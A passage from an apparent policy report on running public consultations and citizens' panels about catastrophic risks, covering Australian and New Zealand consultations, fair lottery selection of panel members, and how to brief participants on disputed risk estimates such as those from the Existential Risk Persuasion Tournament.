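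Australia's interim response of January 2024 was much better. It reported what people had said, matched their concerns to measures, and cited particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. Some respondents had asked for specialised oversight of AI. The government set up a temporary expert group to help design "guardrails" (safety requirements for AI) and promised to explore a permanent advisory body. Aaronson and Moreno still don't consider Australia responsive because they found no real change of policy. That seems harsh on the interim response, but later events support their view.

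The expert group's work ended on 30 September 2024. The same month, the government proposed making guardrails mandatory for AI in high-risk settings. It published a National AI Plan in December 2025, and in March 2026 it replied to a Senate committee that had investigated AI. In that reply, the Australian Government (2026) wrote that established laws, including those on privacy, online safety, consumer protection and discrimination, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It also described a new AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years, which will test the most capable models and advise ministers and regulators but "will not be a regulator" itself.

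The reply does not mention the mandatory guardrails, so someone who sent a comment in 2023, read the interim response and waited for the guardrails would not learn from it what happened to them. It groups 12 recommendations on safety and regulation under a single heading without indicating which of them the government accepts. It does list several further measures, such as a planned duty of care for online platforms, and a government may reasonably decide that existing laws are enough. Still, the consultation ended poorly after a good response, partly because the government treated the response as a single document when the policy took nearly three years to settle.

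This kind of silence may be one reason people expect little from consultations. In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32 per cent of people across member countries thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

### New Zealand's briefing on hazards

In one New Zealand case, outsiders can compare the draft with the final text. The law requires government departments to publish long-term insights briefings, which cover future problems but do not set policy. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Ministry for the Environment published a draft of one, *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards*, in August 2025. The consultation page, Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Building Resilience to Hazards Long-term Insights Briefing* (2025), gives a three-week comment period, from 6 to 27 August.

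The draft covered pandemics, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic activity, severe weather and solar storms. It cited modelling in which a highly infectious and deadly pandemic, expected about once in 200 years, would kill 375,000 to 450,000 New Zealanders, at least 7 per cent of the population, if nobody acted to limit it. The only volcanoes it considered were local, and it did not mention nuclear war or engineered pathogens.

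Wilson, Kerr and Boyd criticized these gaps while the call was still open. In *New government document on hazards*, they named four omissions: catastrophes involving AI, nuclear war, eruptions abroad large enough to dim the sun, and extreme pandemics, including engineered ones. Their example of such an eruption was that of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which caused crop failures and famines in several countries. They also told readers how much time was left to comment.

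In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) explained why distant disasters matter so much to New Zealand, a remote island country. It grows plenty of food but relies on imported fuel and machinery to do so. A nuclear war in the northern hemisphere could stop those imports for years and also cool the climate. Boyd and Wilson argued that officials should overcome their aversion to "scaring the public", and again called for public deliberation.

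The same three researchers had also commissioned a survey of the wider public. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports the 2024 responses of 1,012 adults, weighted to match the population on age, gender, education and ethnicity. It found that 66 per cent wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and 60 per cent wanted a commission or agency to monitor these risks. Between 8 and 15 per cent were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support differed little between the political left and right, but was higher among people who trusted scientists.

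A weighted survey can support a statement about New Zealanders in general, which no number of submissions can do. But it is easy to favour a plan when nobody has stated its trade-offs, and the summary does not report what respondents would have given up for one. Submitters pointed to particular passages and proposed others, which survey respondents could not do. The researchers published the survey summary on 25 September, four weeks after comments closed.

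The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and Ministry for the Environment published the final briefing in November 2025. Set against the draft, it shows these changes:

| What critics asked for | What the final briefing contains |
|---|---|
| Large eruptions abroad | A new passage on eruptions of Tambora's size, which occur once or twice in a thousand years and can cause worldwide crop failures |
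| Nuclear war | No discussion; "armed conflict" appears in an annex that lists national risks |
| Engineered pandemics | No discussion; the passage on pandemics hardly changed |
| Catastrophes involving AI | No discussion; the text names disruption from AI as a security threat and sets such threats aside |
| A public list of national risks | A new annex with 14 hazards and 11 security threats |
| Public deliberation | A new paragraph that cites a citizens' assembly on Auckland's water supply |

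The departments said they left out war, AI and biotechnology because the briefing was limited to hazards, which they define as non-malicious events. They also pointed to a 2023 briefing on national security. This division suits the way government is organised, but some dangers don't fit well in either category. The annex's entry on armed conflict focuses on wars to which New Zealand decides to commit forces, but a nuclear exchange between other countries that cut off the fuel supply would harm New Zealand even if it sent none.

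Boyd and Wilson returned to the briefing in April 2026, during a crisis over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, they called the final version "substantially better" and credited officials for the improvement. They also noted that it mentions liquid fuel only once, in a phrase in the annex, and that the security briefing does not mention it. The annex describes each risk but does not give its likelihood or options for reducing it.

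It is harder to establish whether the comments caused the improvements. Tambora appeared in the August criticism and then in the November text, which suggests a link. Similarly, OraTaiao, a New Zealand climate and health group, asked on the last day for the Treaty of Waitangi to be a foundation of resilience, and the final briefing calls the treaty a "foundational framework" for resilience planning. But the foreword only thanks contributors for their feedback, and the briefing has no section listing their requests and what officials decided. Officials could have planned these additions anyway, or taken them from another source.

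Officials can usually publish small revisions to a proposal without consulting again, but a revision that adds a major cost or a new danger may need another consultation, because the people affected have not yet had a chance to comment on it. In New Zealand, a parliamentary committee examined the final briefing in February 2026. Boyd and Wilson now want the government to publish a list of protective measures alongside its list of risks, so that the public can debate which measures to fund.

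## Choosing a format and recruiting participants

If officials want to know what a cross-section of the public would conclude after studying a proposal, they need a mini-public instead of an open consultation. They then have to decide how many people should take part, how long they should take part, and how to find them.

### Five formats

The average sizes and durations below come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, and the average costs from Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*. Both cover processes held up to October 2019. The last column adds an example risk question that would suit each format.

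| Format | Participants | Meeting time | Average cost | Output | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | €1.82 million | Detailed recommendations | How a country should divide its spending between pandemics, war and other dangers |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | €67,000 | Recommendations | Whether a city should accept a high-security laboratory, and on what conditions |
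| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | No figure | Survey results from before and after | Whether people change their minds about a pause in AI training once they have heard both sides |
| One-day technology assessment forum | 120 at each site | 1 day | No figure | Votes on prepared options | Which of several worked-out methods of deflecting an asteroid to develop |
| Linked community assemblies | 24 in each group, with about four groups | 3.2 days | No figure | A joint report | Where to store emergency food, when regions differ in what they would lack |

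The one-day forum figures are for World Wide Views, and the linked assembly figures are for Germany's planning cells, in which several small groups work on the same question.

The averages for citizens' assemblies come from only six cases, all in Canada and Ireland. Česnulaitytė grouped five shorter processes that were called assemblies with the juries, so a process with that name won't necessarily cost €1.8 million. Belgium's 2024 panel on AI, for example, had 60 members who met over three weekends, according to Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI*. It had more members than most juries but met for far less time than the Irish and Canadian assemblies.

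Length explains much of the difference in cost, but assemblies also cost more per day. Dividing the averages gives roughly €1,100 per participant per day for an assembly and €480 for a jury. Most juries are local, so fewer members need trains and hotels.

Longer formats give participants time to notice what is missing. Members who meet again in three weeks can ask for another witness, which helps when experts disagree about the odds. People at a one-day forum mostly have to accept the options they are given, so that format works best when specialists have already done the technical work and the remaining choice is about values.

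A deliberative poll is the best of the five formats for measuring whether deliberation changed anyone's mind, especially if the organisers also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a poll of this kind on using AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about the three uses. Without a control group, the organisers could not have ruled out news coverage as the cause.

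The time available may determine the format. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied 282 processes for the OECD, estimate that most take six or seven months from the start of recruitment to the last meeting. Nearly half of those with data needed at least 12 weeks of preparation before participants first met. An agency that must decide within three months will struggle to hold anything longer than a short jury or a one-day forum, unless it has a standing panel.

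### The two-stage lottery

In 59 per cent of the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied, organisers used a two-stage lottery. They first invited people or households chosen at random. Those who volunteered formed a pool and gave details such as their age, gender and education. The organisers then drew the panel from this pool at random, within quotas that made the panel resemble the population. Another 22 per cent of the processes used a single stage, usually with a polling company recruiting a stratified sample directly.

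A small town may need about 2,000 invitations and a national process about 30,000. The choice of address list matters as much as the number of invitations, because an electoral roll leaves out residents who are not citizens, and any postal list leaves out people without a fixed address. Yarra Valley Water, an Australian utility, emailed 240,000 customers about a jury on its five-year plan, then posted letters to 5,000 addresses to reach people who were rarely online.

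Suppose an organiser writes to 5,000 adults in a region where 40 per cent have a degree. Two hundred volunteer, and 140 of them are graduates. The panel has 40 places, so it needs 16 graduates and 24 non-graduates to match the region.

| | Invited | Volunteers | Places | Chance for each volunteer | Chance for each person invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 2,000 | 140 | 16 | 11.4% | 0.8% |
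| Others | 3,000 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0.8% |

A simple draw from the pool would have given every volunteer a 20 per cent chance of a place, but the panel would have had 28 graduates on average. With the quota, a volunteer without a degree is three and a half times as likely to get a place as a graduate. Graduates were three and a half times as likely to volunteer, so invited people in both groups have the same overall chance of a place, even though the quota looks unfair to the graduates in the pool.

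Only 2 per cent of the 3,000 non-graduates who received a letter said yes. These 60 people may be unusually confident, curious or free at weekends, and the quota can't correct for that.

### Volunteer bias and attitude quotas

Response rates this low are normal. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, put the typical rate at 2 to 5 per cent. A low rate does no harm if the people who answer are like those who don't, but it becomes a problem when people's reasons for volunteering are connected to the question, as they easily could be with catastrophic risk.

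Suppose 30 per cent of a country is very worried about engineered pandemics. If 6 per cent of the very worried people who receive an invitation volunteer, and 2 per cent of the other recipients do, the overall response rate is 3.2 per cent and 56 per cent of the volunteers are very worried. A larger panel won't correct this, and neither will quotas on age, gender, region and education if worried people are spread evenly across those groups.

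An organiser can check for the problem by putting the same question to the pool and to a representative survey of the population. If the answers differ a lot, a quota on prior concern can bring the panel's level of concern closer to the population's. Climate assemblies have tried this. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that Climate Assembly UK, in 2020, selected members partly by how concerned they were about climate change, and that Toronto's 2019 climate panel asked volunteers whether everyone, themselves included, needed to cut emissions. The French climate convention selected members by demographic traits alone.

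Organizers could also recruit for a range of trust in science. In the New Zealand survey by Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, people who trusted scientists were more likely to want government plans for catastrophes. People who distrust scientists may also be less willing to spend several weekends listening to them. A panel without people who distrust scientists could agree more easily, but a large part of the public might then dismiss its conclusions.

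Organisers have good reasons to set few such quotas. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that people may suspect organisers of adjusting the membership to get the answer they want. Volunteers can also lie. Organisers can check a volunteer's age but not how worried they are, and someone who guesses that the panel is short of unconcerned people has a reason to claim to be one. It's also unclear whether each attitude should get places in proportion to its share of the population or enough places for the people who hold it to be heard. If 3 per cent of people think that AI could end civilisation within ten years, a proportional panel of 40 would include one of them.

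For most catastrophic risks, one question on prior concern and perhaps one on trust in scientists seem worth asking. The organiser should publish the wording and the population figures before the draw, so that critics can check the targets.

### Fair chances under several quotas

When education is the only quota, the organiser can draw 16 names from one box and 24 from another, and everyone in a box has the same chance of being picked. Real panels have four to eight sets of quotas, and each person counts towards all of them. Finding even one panel that meets every quota can then be a hard computing problem.

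Older software picked panel members one by one, avoiding people who seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel but did not account for each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues tested one such method, LEGACY, on the pools for ten real assemblies. In nine, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. These volunteers tended to have many traits that were overrepresented in the pool. Groups defined by only a couple of traits, such as young women, did not seem to be at a disadvantage.

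LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed, makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as the quotas permit. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on upwards. A very small case shows the idea. Six people volunteer for two places, and the panel must have exactly one graduate and exactly one person under 40. Three of the volunteers are young graduates, and there is one older graduate, one young non-graduate and one older non-graduate. Only four panels are valid:

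- the older non-graduate with any one of the three young graduates (three panels)
- the older graduate with the young non-graduate (one panel)

If the organiser draws the first member at random from all six volunteers and then completes the panel, each young graduate has a 22 per cent chance of a place. The older graduate and the young non-graduate each have a 33 per cent chance, and the older non-graduate has a 67 per cent chance. LEXIMIN would give each of the four possible panels a probability of one quarter, so the older non-graduate would have a 75 per cent chance and the other five volunteers would have 25 per cent each. No method can raise the lowest chance above 25 per cent, because no two of the four graduates can be on the same panel, so their chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent.

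A real pool has far too many valid panels to list. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few, calculates the fairest probabilities for them, and searches for the panel that would most improve the result. It adds that panel and repeats the process until no new panel would help. It then draws one panel at random from the list, using the final probabilities.

In the biggest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, and the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03 per cent under LEGACY to at least 2.6 per cent. Organisers can also hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped to turn LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels. Lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning panel's number, and each volunteer could see beforehand how many panels they were on.

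LEXIMIN protects people with low chances of selection but doesn't limit high ones, as the older non-graduate's 75 per cent shows. Someone could therefore get a very high chance by lying about the trait that earns it. The opposite rule keeps the highest chance as low as possible, but earlier research that Baharav and Flanigan (2024) cite in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* found that it often leaves many people with no chance.

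De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, raise a different problem. LEXIMIN's list may contain few panels, so some volunteers' places can depend heavily on whether certain others are selected. Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, gives every valid panel the same probability, and it worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries. Individual chances were less equal than under LEXIMIN. But when de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as age, MAXENTROPY was more likely than LEXIMIN to produce a panel that met those quotas anyway. This could help a panel on catastrophic risk, since the organisers may not know which attitudes to measure. A second version of the algorithm lets organisers set a target chance of selection for each volunteer, so they can combine LEXIMIN's fairness with a wider range of panels.

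### Payment, access and dropout

The lottery can only select from people who are able to attend. Of the 172 processes for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, 44 per cent paid participants, 13 per cent covered only expenses such as transport, and 43 per cent gave nothing. Most of the unpaid processes were local. Other studies they cite suggest that payment attracts young people and people on low incomes, who otherwise tend to stay away. Organisers should first check whether payment would reduce anyone's welfare benefits.

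The French climate convention paid members a daily allowance, compensated those who lost earnings, and covered up to €18 an hour for childcare and up to €110 a night for accommodation. Some members may also need large print, braille or subtitles. People are more willing to give up their weekends if they believe somebody will use the result, so it helps if a minister or mayor signs the invitation.

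Some members will still drop out, often just before the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less secure housing and those with the least education dropped out more often, and these are mostly the people the quotas were meant to bring in.

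Organisers usually recruit alternates to replace people who don't turn up. Some choose a whole second panel with the same quotas, while others add a few extra people from the groups where they expect the most absences. If a fifth of the non-graduates and a twentieth of the graduates on the earlier panel of 40 fail to appear, the panel loses about five non-graduates and one graduate. Six alternates in the panel's own proportions would include only three or four non-graduates, too few to replace those missing.

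Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's chance of dropping out from records of past assemblies. Their program simulates 300 sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. It accounts for combinations of traits, so one alternate who is both young and a non-graduate may cover two likely gaps. In simulations where the estimated dropout chances were correct, a list of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as choosing replacements from the entire pool after seeing who had left.

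The results were less clear when Assos and colleagues tested the method on the people who had actually dropped out of three American assemblies. It came first in one, but in the other two a simpler version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, although only one person had left one of those assemblies. The researchers suspect that their estimates were poor, since they could train on only a few assemblies with matching records. An organiser without good records would probably do better with the simpler version, which still beat the usual methods in the simulations.

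Neither version chooses alternates at random, so a volunteer with a convenient set of traits could be certain of a place on the list, which undoes some of what LEXIMIN achieves. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, avoid this by selecting a panel that can withstand dropouts from the start, while aiming to keep every volunteer's chance between a minimum and a maximum that the organiser sets. Their method also allows for members dropping out together, as they might in a snowstorm. Setting the two limits closer together tends to leave the final panel further from its quotas. They also found that preparing for much worse dropout than actually occurs generally does more harm than preparing too little.

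### People with a stake in the outcome

Everybody has a stake in avoiding a catastrophe, so organisers can't exclude people just for having a stake. They should exclude people who would gain or lose professionally from a particular answer, such as employees of an AI developer or paid campaigners against one, and people who will later decide what to do with the recommendations. The rule should be narrow, because a panel on pandemics that excluded all health care workers would lose nurses and hospital porters, who are a normal part of the population and know things the other members don't.

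People whom the organisers exclude can still appear as witnesses, and Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė recommend giving them equal conditions, so that a rich company gets no more time than a small charity. Hearing interested parties as witnesses lets members question them openly, instead of sitting beside them and perhaps mistaking advocacy for an ordinary opinion.

It's harder to know what to do about people who would bear an unusual share of the danger, such as the neighbours of a planned laboratory for deadly viruses. In about 4 per cent of the OECD's cases, organisers combined random selection with targeted recruitment of hard-to-reach groups. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that giving one group extra seats can distort the discussion. For the laboratory, it would be better to hold a separate jury of neighbours and publish both sets of recommendations, so that officials can see whether the neighbours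 disagree with everyone else.

### What a small group can represent

Even with a perfect response rate, chance would make a small panel differ from the population. The 95 per cent margin of error for a random sample of n people from an evenly divided country is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), which is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 15 for 40. If exactly half the country supports a laboratory ban, a random panel of 40 will usually contain between 14 and 26 supporters, so a vote of 24 to 16 can't show that most of the public would agree.

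Plain random selection can leave out small minorities altogether, a common criticism that *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) discusses. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population has a 13 per cent chance of having nobody on a random panel of 40, and a less than 1 per cent chance on a panel of 100. Quotas can guarantee such a group a seat, and they reduce sampling error on opinions closely linked to the quota traits.

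Volunteer bias adds to the sampling error. In the earlier example of worried volunteers, the bias was 26 points, well above the sampling error for 40 people. Members also influence one another during discussion, so their final votes are not independent. Organisers should report the vote as the panel's own and not as an estimate of national opinion. A small panel is more useful for finding out which arguments survive questioning by people from different backgrounds, and which conditions would make an unpopular option acceptable.

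Running two panels on the same question helps show how much a result depends on who took part. NASA's asteroid forums, which recruited through advertisements, did this almost by accident, and support for taking a boulder from an asteroid was 29 points higher in Boston than in Phoenix. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 12 points only one time in 20, so the two groups probably differed in their membership or in how their discussions went. An organiser who can afford 80 participants could recruit two panels of 40 and see whether they agree.

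## Informing participants about rare and disputed risks

Panel members chosen by lottery learn most of what they know about a catastrophic risk from the organisers, so whoever controls the briefing has considerable influence over the result.

### Writing the briefing

Organisers usually start by having a small team draft a background paper. The team can write for a general audience and has no public position on the issue. An advisory board of specialists who disagree with one another corrects errors and adds missing arguments, and then a few people from outside the field mark whatever they can't follow. At the meetings, witnesses present evidence and answer questions, and participants can ask for further witnesses. NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, uses experts with differing views in its public dialogues and hires outside contractors to run them.

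The commissioning body can bias a briefing through its choice of authors. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. A developer would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. Experts from government and industry would compile three months of training material for the council. But AI companies would also submit constitutions, so their staff could help teach the people judging their work. A federal AI centre would probably vet the material, but a board that included the industry's critics, with the right to publish objections, would be a stronger safeguard.

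Witnesses matter as much as the written material. Elstub and Escobar's *The future of climate assemblies* cites research by Salamon and colleagues, who found that the designers of British climate assemblies gave too little thought to the diversity of witnesses and rarely reported how they had chosen them. It also cites Tilikete's comparison of four assemblies, which found that the type of expertise affected how members saw the problem. A pandemic panel that hears only from virologists, for example, may spend its time on vaccines and never discuss whether hospitals could find enough nurses.

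Organisers can also exclude a view because they consider it too eccentric. *Big bang, low bar* criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing leading scientists' warnings about AI as "fearmongering narratives" when the journal lacked comparable expertise. It argues that even a disputed danger deserves serious attention when the stakes are very high. That is a good reason to hear a witness, but it shouldn't by itself determine how much time or money the danger gets, or anyone with a frightening enough story could take over the agenda.

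Participants will rarely notice that an argument is missing, so their satisfaction with a briefing is weak evidence that it is balanced. A better check is to ask each specialist to approve the passage that presents their own case, and to publish any refusal. Outsiders can check whether the briefing gives figures for the costs of every option or only for those of the option its writers dislike. Organisers can also survey participants after the briefing but before the discussion. A large shift in opinion at that point shows which passages to re-examine, though it doesn't prove bias, since the evidence may favour one side.

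Organisers also have to limit the subject. According to Elstub and Escobar, climate assemblies have often had agendas too broad for the time available, and splitting members into topic groups meant that each learned about only part of what the assembly recommended. A panel on "all catastrophic risks" would have the same problem.

### Presenting small probabilities

Suppose that a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. Few people would worry about that, but the chance of at least one disaster grows with time. If the yearly chance is p, the chance over n years is:

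1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. A briefing can also describe this as 1,000 identical countries, of which about 49 would suffer at least one such disaster within 50 years and 951 would not.

| Chance each year | Chance over 50 years | Countries affected out of 1,000 |
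|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5 |

The same risk sounds negligible as a yearly figure but not as a 50-year figure, so participants should see both. The formula assumes that the chance stays constant and that one year doesn't affect the next. This is reasonable for asteroid impacts but much less so for nuclear war or AI, where the danger depends on politics and technology. A briefing on nuclear war or AI should instead give an estimate for a stated period.

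Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Before the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. General David Gray, one of the planners, had meant about 30 per cent. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* recounts that Gray came to believe his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared how 1,202 people interpreted probabilities with a scheme that assigned a numerical range to each verbal expression. People's interpretations matched the scheme better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Those who saw numbers also distinguished better between low and high probabilities.

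Asking participants to estimate probabilities raises another difficulty, because their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, people from the same sample completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, about 1 in 300,000. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

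FRI changed both the format and the examples, so this survey can't show which mattered more, but most respondents had no stable number in mind. An assembly's estimate of the chance of extinction is therefore of little use to officials, and organisers should instead spend the time on which risks members would accept and what they would pay to reduce them.

### The persuasion tournament

Specialists don't agree on the numbers either. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues at FRI ran from June to October 2022 and reported in 2023, was the largest attempt to find out whether discussion would narrow their disagreement. Some of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two.

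Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group and later in mixed teams. They also wrote out their reasons. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored soon enough to pay the winners, FRI offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

The table below gives median estimates for the period to 2100, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the discussion beneath it. A catastrophe here means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years.

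| | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimates for AI and for nuclear war were seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a proof by the mathematician Robert Aumann that such disagreement cannot last among perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions. Real people, however, start from different assumptions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially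 on distant events, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

The format may also have been at fault. One participant who commented on FRI's announcement complained of hastily written notes, waits of more than a week for feedback, and a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complex topics.

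The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. They read, wrote and held video calls over eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the worried group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Some of the worried participants attributed their change to events outside the project, such as policymakers' growing attention to AI. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

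The two groups differed more on how to reason about the future. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Their estimates were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

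Events have since settled 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. One reached it that month. The experts were closer on that question, but they had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and were further off than the superforecasters on both. Overall the groups were about equally accurate, and short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, so these results do not show which group is right about extinction.

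### What to tell participants when estimates differ tenfold

Averaging two estimates is simple but can mislead. The average of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, which is neither group's typical view. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* warns that averaging in such cases may overstate precision, and favours keeping a set of probabilities. FRI found that taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy on short-run questions, but with two opposed camps, the median depends mainly on how many people the organisers invited from each.

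A briefing should also explain how researchers found the experts. Among those in the 2022 tournament, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, against 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. A fair passage about AI could therefore read:

In one study, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among skilled general forecasters. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. The specialists may have been more worried than others in their field, and nobody has a proven record of forecasting so far ahead.

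Participants should then hear each side's reasons and what evidence would change their minds. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. FRI still expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups.

Sometimes the gap between experts' estimates doesn't affect the decision. One sceptic in the project argued that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both are far too high. This argument is more convincing for cheap precautions than for expensive ones. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country £5 trillion and a programme would halve its probability. If the programme costs £100 million a year, it pays for itself when the yearly risk is above 1 in 25,000, but if it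 costs £1 billion a year, the risk must be above 1 in 2,500. If one group of experts estimates the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, both estimates justify the cheap programme, but only the higher estimate justifies the expensive one.

### Deciding without agreed odds

Decision-making under deep uncertainty extends this reasoning. Analysts ask how each option would perform in many possible futures, rather than first deciding which future is most likely. Balzer (2026) describes a standard way to organise the problem, in which participants list outside factors, available policies, the relationships between them and measures of success. A country preparing for a pandemic could do this as follows.

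1. Participants say what they want to protect, such as lives, schooling and jobs, and how to measure it.
2. Specialists and participants list possible policies.
3. Specialists list what the government cannot control, including how fast a virus spreads and whether a vaccine arrives in time.
4. Analysts build a model that links policies and outside factors to results. If experts disagree about the links, they build several.
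5. They run every policy through many combinations of outside factors and look for those in which it fails badly.
6. Participants and specialists improve the policies, choose one that performs tolerably in most futures, and agree on warning signs that would make them change course.

Here is a very small version, with invented numbers of deaths in thousands:

| Policy | Known flu strain | New virus, fast vaccine | New virus, no vaccine |
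|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile an existing vaccine | 5 | 80 | 200 |
| Build a factory that can switch vaccines | 15 | 25 | 190 |
| Buy masks and improve ventilation | 25 | 40 | 90 |

One way to compare these policies is by regret, meaning how much worse a policy turns out than the best one for that future. The stockpile's greatest regret is 110,000 deaths, because in the last column it leads to 200,000 deaths, while masks and ventilation lead to 90,000. The greatest regret is 100,000 for the factory and only 20,000 for masks and ventilation. A government that wanted to keep its greatest regret as small as possible would choose masks and ventilation, although that policy does worst if the known strain arrives. It might then add a small stockpile and recalculate.

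The method still requires judgement about probabilities, because somebody decides which futures to include, and including a far-fetched one could change the answer. Participants therefore need to know who chose the futures and to see whether removing one changes the result.

### The Odyssean Process

The Odyssean Process combines this method with a citizens' assembly and horizon scanning, a structured search by experts for early signs of new dangers. The Odyssean Institute, which published the design in 2023, says the public should deliberate alone first, so that the experts' list of dangers does not shape the public's initial values. Citizens would then see the experts' findings, help set the criteria for the models, and refine their proposals over several rounds. The assembly would make the final decision on what to recommend.

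When the institute presented the idea online, one reader objected that members of an ordinary assembly can check each other's reasoning, but most could not check a sophisticated model, so whoever ran the model could steer the whole process. The institute replied that it would teach participants about the limits of models and show ranges of uncertainty. This would help people distrust a model in general, but not find a particular mistake. The reader's suggestion that several teams bring competing models seems more useful, because participants could ask why the results differ.

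By the Odyssean Institute's own account, nobody had combined all three parts as of 2023. The institute began the first full trial in February 2026 with expert foresight exercises on AI risk, and a national citizens' assembly on AI in the United Kingdom is due to finish in November. The trial is still under way, so there is no evidence yet on whether the combination produces better advice than an assembly alone.

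The institute has tested some related methods in a series of six workshops, which Balzer describes. It applied the series first to the indirect effects of a nuclear strike and then to AI regulation in India. Participants in the nuclear exercise proposed local stores of emergency equipment, seed banks and crops that tolerate ultraviolet light. They were specialists, such as humanitarian planners and supply-chain analysts, so the exercise shows that specialists can use these methods on a catastrophic risk but provides little evidence of how a panel chosen by lottery would cope.

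### Speaking for future people

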